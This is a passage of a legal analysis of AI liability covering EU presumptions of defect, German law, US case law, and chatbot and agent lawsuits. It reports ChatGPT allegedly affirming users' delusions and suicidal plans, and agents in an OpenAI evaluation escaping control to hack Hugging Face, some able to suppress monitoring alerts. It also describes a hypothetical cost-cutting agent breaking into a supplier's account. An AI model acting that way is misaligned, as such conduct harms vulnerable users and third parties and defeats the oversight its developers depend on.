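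The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. A robot that exceeds a legal speed limit for pavements would qualify. A product without legally required logging equipment would also qualify, according to recital 46, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles (Council of the EU, 2024). A company can therefore no longer count on being safer from liability without a log, at least where a law requires one.

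Here the manufacturer would try to show that the requirement does not apply to its robot, or that it protects against a different kind of harm. A rule against radio interference, for example, isn't meant to prevent broken wrists. Breaking a voluntary industry standard isn't enough to move the burden of proof either.

*Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Wagner, 2026), an expert opinion for the German parliament, identifies a contradiction in this rule. Under Article 7, a product that breaches the safety requirements set by law is defective, and the defendant has nothing to rebut. Under Article 10, the same breach only creates a presumption of defectiveness, which the defendant can rebut. Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, expects that the EU's Court of Justice will have to resolve this. The court could perhaps apply Article 7 to requirements that make the product itself safer,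 such as working brakes, and Article 10 to those that only produce evidence, such as logging, since a robot without a log may still be perfectly safe.

The last ground is an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The Council of the EU gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. This ground resembles the American malfunction doctrine, which allows a jury to infer a defect. A European court, however, must presume the defect once the claimant shows that the malfunction caused the damage.

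If the robot drove at a steady speed into a pedestrian who had been standing in plain view, she could rely on this ground. The manufacturer would reply that nothing obviously malfunctioned, because it was dusk, she moved, and the robot applied its threshold exactly as its engineers intended. That is a good reply, and it would work for many AI errors, because a wrong output from a system known to be imperfect is much less obviously a malfunction than an exploding bottle.

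### Presuming that the defect caused the damage

If a product is shown to be defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. Under Recital 47, judges should decide what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases. A broken wrist is a typical result of a robot's failure to brake for people, so the pedestrian should have little trouble obtaining the presumption.

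The manufacturer can still argue that the pedestrian stepped out half a metre ahead of the robot, which would have hit her at any threshold, but it now has to prove this. If the experts' simulations disagree because nobody knows how well the tyres gripped, the doubt counts against the manufacturer instead of the pedestrian.

This rule is hard to apply to newer kinds of harm. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so the boy who became depressed after months with a companion robot could claim. But there are few similar cases to compare his with, and depression has many other causes. The rule also doesn't settle whether a claimant can combine presumptions. The claimant would argue that a defect is "established" if the court has presumed it and the manufacturer has not rebutted it. The manufacturer would answer that only a proven defect counts. If the manufacturer is right,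 a company gains by hiding its evidence, because the claimant then has only a presumed defect.

### When proof is excessively difficult

The fourth paragraph of Article 10 matters most for opaque AI systems. It applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The court must then presume the point she cannot prove if she shows that it is likely.

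Recital 48 explains how judges should apply this to AI. The difficulty may come from the technology, such as machine learning, or from a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. She has to argue why the proof is too difficult, but does not have to prove that it is. She also need not explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. The defendant may contest all of this.

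Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything, but this robot uses a single model that turns camera images directly into wheel commands. The pedestrian's expert can compare the old and new versions of the model, but has no detection list or braking threshold to examine. The expert simulates the corner at dusk 1,000 times with each version. The new version hits the pedestrian in 12% of runs and the old one in 3%. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability that the update was necessary for the collision is at least 75%.

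A German judge who must have no reasonable doubt might well reject the claim on that evidence. Under the fourth paragraph, the same evidence should be enough to show that causation is likely, provided the simulation accurately reproduces the event. The pedestrian must also show that the new version was likely to be defective. A fourfold rise in collisions is good evidence of that, unless the update prevented worse accidents elsewhere.

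The manufacturer can reply that proof was not excessively difficult if the pedestrian's expert could run 2,000 simulations. The pedestrian can answer that the difficulty lies in meeting the usual standard of proof, not in running a test. The manufacturer can also argue that the old version did better only in this one situation, and that under Article 7 a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists.

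The directive does not define "likely". Recital 48 contrasts it with the usual national standard, which often requires a high degree of probability. A claimant with a case that is 75% likely to be true gains a great deal in a country where judges require near-certainty. She may gain nothing where judges already require only "more likely than not", unless the Court of Justice decides that "likely" can mean less than 50%.

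Another problem arises when both the defect and causation are hard to prove. If the robot is 60% likely to be defective, and a defect would be 60% likely to have caused the injury, a court that considered the two points separately might presume both, even though the probability that a defect caused the injury is only 36%. The manufacturer can argue that a causal link is likely only if it is likely both that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. That seems the better reading, since recital 48 requires the defect to be "a likely cause of the damage".

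### Rebuttal and defences

The fifth paragraph gives the defendant the right to rebut any of these presumptions. How hard that is depends on which fact the court has presumed. The manufacturer can challenge causation by running its own simulation with its own model. Proving that an opaque model had no defect may be much harder, because the manufacturer's engineers may not understand the model's decision any better than the pedestrian does.

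Article 11 lists defences that the manufacturer has to prove. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.

The development risk defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI companies may find it attractive, since nobody can predict everything a trained model will do. But it has had little success so far, and Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with the German version. A provider that knows its models sometimes fail in unexpected ways would also have trouble claiming that such failures were undiscoverable, though it might succeed with an entirely new type of failure.

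The directive also makes it easier to claim when several companies could be at fault. If a defective component made the robot defective, the robot's manufacturer and the component's manufacturer are both liable, and the pedestrian can claim the full amount from either. She doesn't have to find out whether the camera supplier or the software supplier made the mistake; the companies can dispute that among themselves afterwards.

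### Claims that stay outside

Only natural persons can claim, so the supermarket couldn't use these rules to recover its lost business after an accident. The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a defective product causes a pile-up, the owner of a private car can therefore rely on the directive but the owner of a delivery van cannot, which Wagner calls absurd. Free and open-source software is also exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

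Products already on the market or in service by 8 December 2026 stay under the old law. The directive originally set the cut-off at 9 December, which left products first sold that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. The date matters especially for software, because providers keep changing it after release. According to the German government's notes, updating a program already on the market brings it under the new law only if the change is substantial enough to make it a new product. Among other things, the change must create a new danger or increase an existing one. When a provider replaces the model behind an existing chatbot, the parties will probably argue about whether it has updated the old product or launched a new one.

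The largest gap in the new directive's coverage of AI may be harm caused by information. In *Krone*, decided under the old directive in 2021, the Court of Justice held that incorrect health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner concludes that grossly wrong medical advice does not make a chatbot defective either, even if the user falls ill, because recital 13 of the new directive excludes information from the definition of a product. He thinks this result is right because a product safety test is a poor way to balance free expression against other rights.

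Wagner also concedes that the new directive has weakened the part of the reasoning in *Krone* that depended on excluding services. A claimant could argue, as in *Garcia*, that the defect lies in the software's design and not in any particular sentence it produced. If European courts reject that argument, Article 10 will help a person injured by a robot but not one injured by following a chatbot's advice, who will have to prove fault under the ordinary rules.

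### The German law

A directive takes effect through national laws, and Germany's law is the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, scheduled its vote on the bill for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the bill that month, and the new law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

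Section 20 of the bill as the government introduced it followed Article 10 closely, but the government's notes describe the rule on excessive difficulty as a lower standard of proof, not as a presumption. The distinction could matter to a defendant, which normally has to prove the opposite to defeat a presumption in a German court. Against a lower standard, it would need only to raise enough doubt that the defect no longer seemed likely. However, the notes do not apply the distinction consistently, because they cite the ordinary rule on rebutting presumptions for both.

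They also limit what the presumptions can be used to prove. The pedestrian can use them to show that the defect caused her broken wrist, but not that the broken wrist caused her lost earnings. The government reasons that the manufacturer knows more than she does about its product, but not about her earnings.

Business groups objected mainly to the rules on evidence. In a statement of 5 March 2026, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) called for procedural fairness in sections 19 and 20, on disclosure duties and presumptions (Bundestag, 2026). Other critics warned of American-style discovery and of claimants who sue first and then search the company's files for grounds.

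The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, accepted that the directive left Germany little choice. It wanted the law to forbid such searches expressly and to require claimants to describe the evidence they wanted as precisely as they reasonably could. It also disputed the government's cost estimate, which assumed that parties would request disclosure in only 10% of cases and that each request would take a court 30 minutes. Thirty minutes seems optimistic for a request for a model's training records, which could provoke technical arguments.

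Wagner told the legal affairs committee that most of these complaints came too late. Companies should have made them in Brussels while the EU was negotiating the directive, since Germany has to implement it and cannot correct it. He approved of the bill overall but wanted a procedure that would let a company show its secrets to the court and a neutral expert without showing them to the claimant. This would protect an AI provider's model weights, though the claimant would have to trust an expert she could not question properly.

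Other countries are further behind. In a blog post of 4 December, *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) reports that Austria had consulted on a draft law but its government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a country implements a directive, claimants there cannot normally rely on it against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

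### The AI Liability Directive that never came

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped people whom product liability does not cover, including those who suffer discrimination or purely financial loss where national law allows such claims.

Suppose the pedestrian sues the supermarket because its staff ignored an instruction to keep the robot indoors in heavy rain. Under the proposal, she would have had to show that the supermarket had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's behaviour, and that this behaviour injured her. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the robot not to brake. She would not have had to prove the most technical part of link 2, but she would still have had to prove the supermarket's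 fault and link 3.

The presumption would not have applied to high-risk AI systems if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal would also have let people seek evidence about high-risk systems before suing.

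The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Wagner welcomes the withdrawal but argues that every civil claimant should have a right to evidence. He finds it absurd that the German product liability bill grants this right while people with severe injuries who have to sue on other grounds may not have it. The withdrawn directive would have closed part of that gap, but only for AI.

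### Older ways of shifting the burden

American and German judges were shifting the burden of proof long before legislators considered AI. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), falling timber injured a man operating a loader on a building site. The California Supreme Court held that once a claimant proves that the product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer has most of the relevant technical knowledge. Most other states leave this burden on the claimant.

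Under *Barker*, if the pedestrian could show that the 50% threshold caused the collision, the manufacturer would have to justify the threshold with its own data on how often a more sensitive robot brakes for shadows. That would help her a good deal, but an opaque system causes the most trouble when she tries to prove causation.

*Summers v. Tice* (1948) shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendants. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Because he could not know whose gun it came from, the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. The rule would fit an accident in which two companies' robots both drove carelessly and the video is too blurred to show which one hit the pedestrian. It does not fit the usual AI supply chain. If only one of the camera and software suppliers made a mistake,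 shifting the burden to both would also put it on a company that did nothing wrong.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). About 200 companies had made DES, a drug that women took to prevent miscarriage and that was linked to cancer in their daughters. Decades later, a daughter could rarely find out which company had made the pills her mother took. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

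Market share was a fair measure in *Sindell* because the companies all used the same formula. Competing AI models differ, and a careful provider with 40% of the market may cause far less harm than a reckless one with 5%. The closest match would be an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that many companies host in identical form. If a user could not tell which host had served her, the *Sindell* approach might work. But if the flaw lay in the model itself, she could sue its developer instead.

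*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is the most useful of these cases for AI. A man and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw how it happened. California law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. A lifeguard might have saved them and would also have been a witness. Because the motel's breach had contributed to the lack of evidence, the court required the motel to prove that the breach had not caused the deaths.

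A required human supervisor for an AI system has the same two functions. If a company breached a duty to supervise its robots, a claimant could argue that the company should have to prove that a supervisor would have made no difference. The argument is weaker for a missing log, because a log records an accident but does not usually prevent one. If the company had no duty to supervise or to log, *Haft* does not help the claimant, much as the defendants in *Walkie Check* escaped sanctions for recordings they had never made.

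The duty to secure findings (*Befundsicherungspflicht*) in German law comes from a 1988 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice about a returnable lemonade bottle that exploded and injured a small child. Since reused bottles may have hairline cracks, the bottler had to inspect each bottle and secure the result of the inspection. If it had not done so, it had to prove that the crack appeared only after the bottle left its premises.

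By analogy, a provider that updates a robot's software every week might have to test each version and keep the results. But the court designed the duty for products with a particular risk of hidden damage, and it resolves only the question of when a defect arose. The EU directive already makes the manufacturer prove that point, so the older rule would mainly help claimants outside the directive, such as the owner of the delivery van. The owner would also benefit from a 1968 decision about contaminated chicken vaccine, which requires a German manufacturer whose defective product has caused damage to prove that it was not at fault, even though the claim is based on fault.

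### England's presumption that computers work

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its output. Parliament abolished this requirement, and the general presumption took its place.

The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon reported that money was missing, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. One was Seema Misra, who went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had asked for more data about the software but did not get all of it.

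In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. The presumption was only part of what went wrong. The Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose known problems with Horizon. The two failures reinforced each other because a defendant had to produce evidence that the computer was faulty, and the prosecutor had that evidence.

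In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that any new safeguards exempt routine material such as text messages, digital photographs and breathalyser readings, because it would be impractical for prosecutors to call a software expert for every photograph. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

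The presumption that a computer was working properly fits AI particularly badly. A calculator that is working properly gives correct answers, but an image-reading system can be working properly and still miss 5% of tumours. A court that presumes the system was working properly therefore still knows very little about whether a particular output was right. The presumption could also help either side in a civil case. The pedestrian might use it to support a log that shows the robot moving at the moment of impact, and the manufacturer might use it to support one that shows her stepping out.

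### Whether the burden should move

The main argument for shifting the burden is that the manufacturer has the model, the test results and the engineers, while an injured pedestrian has only medical evidence of her injury, such as an X-ray. If she loses whenever other evidence is missing, the manufacturer has little reason to collect it. Shifting the burden gives the manufacturer a reason to keep good logs, which would also help it defeat unfounded claims.

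The main argument against these rules is that companies will pay for harm they did not cause. If 100 pedestrians have broken wrists, and the evidence in each case makes it 60% likely that a defect was responsible, a court that requires near-certainty will reject all 100 claims, and about 60 people will wrongly get nothing. A court that accepts "likely" will grant all 100, and the manufacturer will wrongly pay about 40. The lower standard produces fewer mistakes here. But if courts accepted claims that were only 36% likely to be valid, as they might by considering defect and causation separately, they would wrongly grant about 64 of every 100 claims to avoid wrongly rejecting 36.

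Such costs also affect people other than the manufacturer's shareholders. The manufacturer may raise its prices, keep robots away from streets where they would be useful, or make them brake so readily that they cause other accidents. The Bundesrat asked the German government to watch the economic effects from the start rather than wait for the EU's first official review, due by December 2030.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence the court sees, but both sides of this calculation treat the evidence as fixed. If the manufacturer has a log that would settle the 100 cases, a presumption gives it a strong reason to produce the log, and most of the mistakes in both directions disappear. This is why the presumption for withheld evidence is easy to defend, and why the English rule did so much damage when used by a prosecutor that withheld its records.

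The argument from unequal knowledge is much weaker when the manufacturer has disclosed everything and still cannot explain what its model did, because a presumption can't bring out evidence that doesn't exist. Supporters of the presumption must instead argue that whoever sells an opaque machine, profits from it and can insure against its failures should bear the cost of not understanding it. That argument is respectable, but it supports making manufacturers pay whether or not there was a defect. The EU's legislators did not go that far, and they wrote in recital 48 that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. Judges can respect that choice by insisting on evidence that a defect was likely, such as a fourfold rise in collisions across 2,000 simulations, and by refusing to treat a model's opacity as evidence that it was defective.

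## Harm that passed through a person's choice or an AI agent's own action

In most of the accidents discussed so far, a machine did the damage directly, but in a growing number of lawsuits the system only produced words, and a person then acted on them. The claimant can often prove what the system wrote, because the conversation survives. It is harder to show that the words changed what the person did (link 3) and that the person's own choice does not end the provider's responsibility (link 4). When an AI agent does something nobody told it to do, there is no such person to blame, so the provider may try to blame the agent.

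### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The twelve Californian lawsuits over ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" are now grouped in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. In such a proceeding, one judge manages discovery and pretrial motions for similar cases from different counties, but each claimant still has to prove what happened to one particular person. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, set no trial date and paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over.

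The lawyers who asked for the cases to be coordinated began with eight, five of them over deaths. All eight concern the model GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The claimants all blame the same features, including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt. OpenAI supported coordination, but Adam Raine's father opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son.

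More lawsuits have followed. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted over 20 pending against OpenAI by June and noted that Character.AI, the company behind the app in *Garcia*, had settled. As of 6 December 2026, no jury was known to have decided a chatbot death case.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's design choices led to his dependence on ChatGPT, and that this dependence led to his death. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* summarises the main allegations, which are that ChatGPT advised him on methods, offered to help draft a suicide note and, when he worried that his parents would blame themselves, told him that he did not owe them survival. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages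 for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

OpenAI replied that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. The company also argued that he had broken the terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using the service for self-harm.

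His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT, and if so, his parents' claim would fail. But he had told ChatGPT about those thoughts, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that his death was unforeseeable. The referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the system detected danger more than 100 times and kept talking to him.

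The terms of use are a weaker defence. In California a minor can generally cancel a contract, and misuse defeats a product claim only if it was too extraordinary for the maker to foresee. A maker can easily foresee that a teenager will use a chatbot without asking his parents. A jury could still reduce the damages because of his conduct.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Mathias Habib's family in a case filed in October 2026, says that he was a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, and that police found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. If that is right, OpenAI cannot blame earlier illness, its most obvious alternative explanation. But the family would still be arguing by elimination, as the claimants' expert did in *Bookout*, and a teenager can be in distress without anyone noticing.

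### When suicide or a crime breaks the chain

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they reasoned that a person who deliberately ends his life has made an independent choice. They recognised two main exceptions. A defendant could be liable if its wrongdoing had caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse, or if it had charge of the person, as a psychiatric hospital does. The ChatGPT claimants are clearly aiming at the first exception. In all five original death cases, they allege that ChatGPT caused delusional disorder as well as suicidal thoughts.

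Foreseeability is another way around the old rule. An act does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unattended cannot escape liability because he harmed himself. This is why the plaintiffs argue that the harm was predictable. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks, who survived a mental health crisis, calls the crisis the foreseeable consequence of OpenAI's decision to cut back safety testing.

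Older Californian cases support both sides. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a young man killed himself after pastors had counselled him, and the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists had no duty to prevent the suicide. OpenAI could argue that it owes ChatGPT's users no greater duty than a pastor owes the people he counsels. The claimants can answer that Nally's parents mainly accused the pastors of doing too little, whereas ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide.

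In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court refused to hold a singer and his record company liable for a listener's suicide, partly because the suicide was not foreseeable. But in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station was held liable for a fatal crash because its contest invited reckless driving. The station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road.

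Unlike a singer addressing millions of strangers, a chatbot answers one person and may have stored his earlier messages. The more it has stored about his state of mind, the less convincing the comparison with a recorded song becomes. New legislation weakens the defence further. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that California will require AI companies to have guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm. A company can hardly call a danger unforeseeable when the law requires it to guard against it, although this doesn't prove what OpenAI could foresee in April 2025.

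When the user harms somebody else, the act is usually a crime. Under California's model jury instruction for such cases, the defendant escapes liability if it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to commit this type of act. The parties then dispute how much the company knew. In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to use in a California case, where a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

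Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. First County Bank's case over Adams's death is in the coordinated proceeding, while Soelberg's estate sued over his death in federal court, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*.

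On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss *Lyons* or pause it until the state case was over. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ for violence and self-harm. The ruling implies that a company might be liable for only one of two deaths that followed the same conversations, though it doesn't decide causation.

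Adams's estate has some advantages over her son's. She did not choose what happened, and OpenAI cannot hold a user's breach of its terms against her. But her estate has to show that OpenAI could foresee violence against others, and evidence that the company knew about users who harmed themselves may not be enough.

### What a transcript can prove

A complete transcript comes close to settling link 1. It shows what ChatGPT wrote, what the user had already disclosed, and when each referral to help came. The timing matters because 100 referrals in the early months would mean less if there were none on the last night. In California, if one side puts part of a conversation into evidence, the other can generally introduce the rest, so a claimant who quotes the worst messages should expect the jury to see the referrals too.

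The order of events is some evidence on link 3. The claimants' account becomes more plausible if the user never mentioned suicide until the chatbot raised it, while OpenAI's becomes more plausible if he brought it up on the first day.

But neither the transcript nor a replay of the model can show what he would have done without the chatbot. The transcript also omits anything he did not tell the chatbot, such as a quarrel at school or a conversation on another app.

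Zane Shamblin's case shows that the best evidence of a defect may be poor evidence of causation. At about four in the morning on the day he died, Shamblin, who was 23, told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. According to the complaint, it answered with praise and a farewell. That answer would easily persuade a jury that a safeguard had failed. But he had already announced his decision, so his parents have to show either that a different answer would have interrupted him or that earlier conversations had brought him to that point. The earlier messages may have mattered more, but it is harder to single out any of them.

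Claimants can fill part of the gap with medical records, phone data and testimony from friends. They may also commission a psychological autopsy, in which a clinician reconstructs the dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. The clinician already knows the outcome, so the defence will ask whether the same method could distinguish the dead person from users who had similar conversations and survived. Proving general causation, that chatbots can cause suicide at all, requires evidence about many users.

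### Doctors who follow or ignore a recommendation

A doctor is supposed to question an AI system's output before acting on it. Suppose a hospital's image-reading system marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and both have missed a visible tumour. The patient can sue the radiologist for reading the scan carelessly and the system's provider for a defective product. The provider will argue that its system only advised the radiologist, and that she would have missed the tumour anyway.

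The best evidence that an AI system's output changed a radiologist's decision is a record of what she thought before she saw it. If the software makes her enter a provisional finding, and she changed "suspicious" to "clear" a minute after opening the system's result, the patient has a strong case that the result changed the radiologist's mind. If she had already written "clear", the system did not mislead her, though it failed to correct her. Without that record, the parties have to rely on her testimony, and she has a reason to blame the software. Time stamps can at least show whether she opened the result before she signed her report.

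An experiment could also help. Suppose radiologists who read similar scans without the system miss 10% of visible tumours, and those who first see a wrong "clear" result miss 25%. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability that the wrong result was necessary for a miss is at least (25 − 10)/25, or 60%. That figure could satisfy an American jury if the researchers decided at random who saw the result. It would be much less persuasive in a case involving a radiologist who habitually ignored the system.

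If the system marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the patient will use the mark as evidence against the radiologist, but it may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 scans contain a tumour, and that the system marks 19 of them but also marks 5% of the healthy scans. It then produces 19 correct marks and 99 false ones, so dismissing a mark would be right 84% of the time. The patient has to show that a competent radiologist would have acted on this particular mark, and that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

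When the patient complains about missing warnings, most American states apply a different rule, called the learned intermediary rule. It requires the maker of a prescription drug or medical device to warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for that patient. The provider would rely on this rule if it had told the hospital that its system often misses tumours in dense tissue. Even if it gave no such warning, the claim can fail if the doctor testifies that she would have done the same thing anyway.

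California's Supreme Court allowed another route in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy. It held that a patient can succeed in a claim over an inadequate warning even if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment after a stronger one. The patient has to show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning, and that a reasonable person in the patient's position would then have refused. This could help someone whose doctor proposed an operation on an AI system's advice. It does little to help the patient with the missed tumour, who had no decision to make about how the hospital read the scan.

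The learned intermediary rule fits opaque systems badly in one respect. A doctor can weigh a warning about error rates without understanding a neural network, but she may be unable to tell which individual results are wrong. Federal law addresses a similar difficulty by exempting some clinical software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Because the learned intermediary rule concerns warnings, it is not normally a defence to a claim that the system's design was defective.

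A doctor's mistake is usually not a superseding cause. A provider that sells a system to busy hospitals can expect some radiologists to trust it too much, so over-reliance is hardly extraordinary. Under the EU's more explicit product liability directive, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same if a third party's act contributed to the damage, although the injured person's own fault can reduce it.

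The learned intermediary rule does not protect a developer when its chatbot advises the patient directly. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping a woman alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Link 4 is easier for these claimants than for the families in the suicide cases, because people commonly ask for advice in order to follow it. On link 3, the pastor still has to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor in time.

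### California's ban on blaming the AI

When an agent acts on its own initiative, its provider might argue that the agent's decision was the real cause of the harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided before agents were common, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's similar suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant.

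The ban is narrow. The statute expressly lets the defendant raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. It also doesn't create a new claim or move the burden of proof. If the delivery robot had hit the pedestrian in California, its manufacturer could not argue that the robot made its own decision, but it could still argue that she stepped out too late for any robot to stop, or that the supermarket had ignored the manufacturer's instructions.

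Foreseeability is the difficult case. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud computing bill, and the agent breaks into a supplier's account to change the prices. The company cannot argue that the agent is responsible, but it can make nearly the same argument by saying that no reasonable company would have expected a cost-cutting agent to commit a crime. To do so, it has to discuss what people knew and did, such as what its engineers knew about similar agents and why they gave this one access to the internet, and Kim thinks courts should look at this too.

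The strength of this defence depends on how precisely the defendant had to foresee the harm. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and the statute leaves them to decide how broadly to define that kind. If a court defines it as an agent breaking into another company's system, the supplier has a strong case, because several laboratories have reported such incidents. If the court defines it more narrowly, as an agent altering a supplier's prices, the defence looks much stronger.

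### California v. OpenAI

The most prominent test of this argument began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July, about 700 agents in an OpenAI evaluation hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI tools and data, without human direction. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

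Bonta relies on general law, namely the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's new AI safety law did not cover the hack, which may be one reason for his choice. Bonta wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the court to make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

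*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The two sides will probably argue mostly about those incidents. If an agent had already left its test environment in May, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected the July attack. An agent deleting the wrong file would not be strong evidence, and OpenAI could not have learned from a September incident before the attack.

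OpenAI has publicly replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. The first point may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it is a weak argument against foreseeability, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that the whole industry has identified.

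The strengthened safeguards are also of limited use to Bonta, because California's rules of evidence generally bar a party from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, so that companies are not punished for fixing things. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that some of its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Because the disclosure came after the attack, it supports an order about future conduct better than it supports a claim about what the company could foresee in July.

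Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects jurors to treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is a consultant's prediction, but it describes a real danger for defendants. Once people know that 700 agents attacked another company, they can easily believe that anyone could have foreseen it. A developer's best protection is a record, made before the test, of which escapes its engineers considered and what they did to prevent them.

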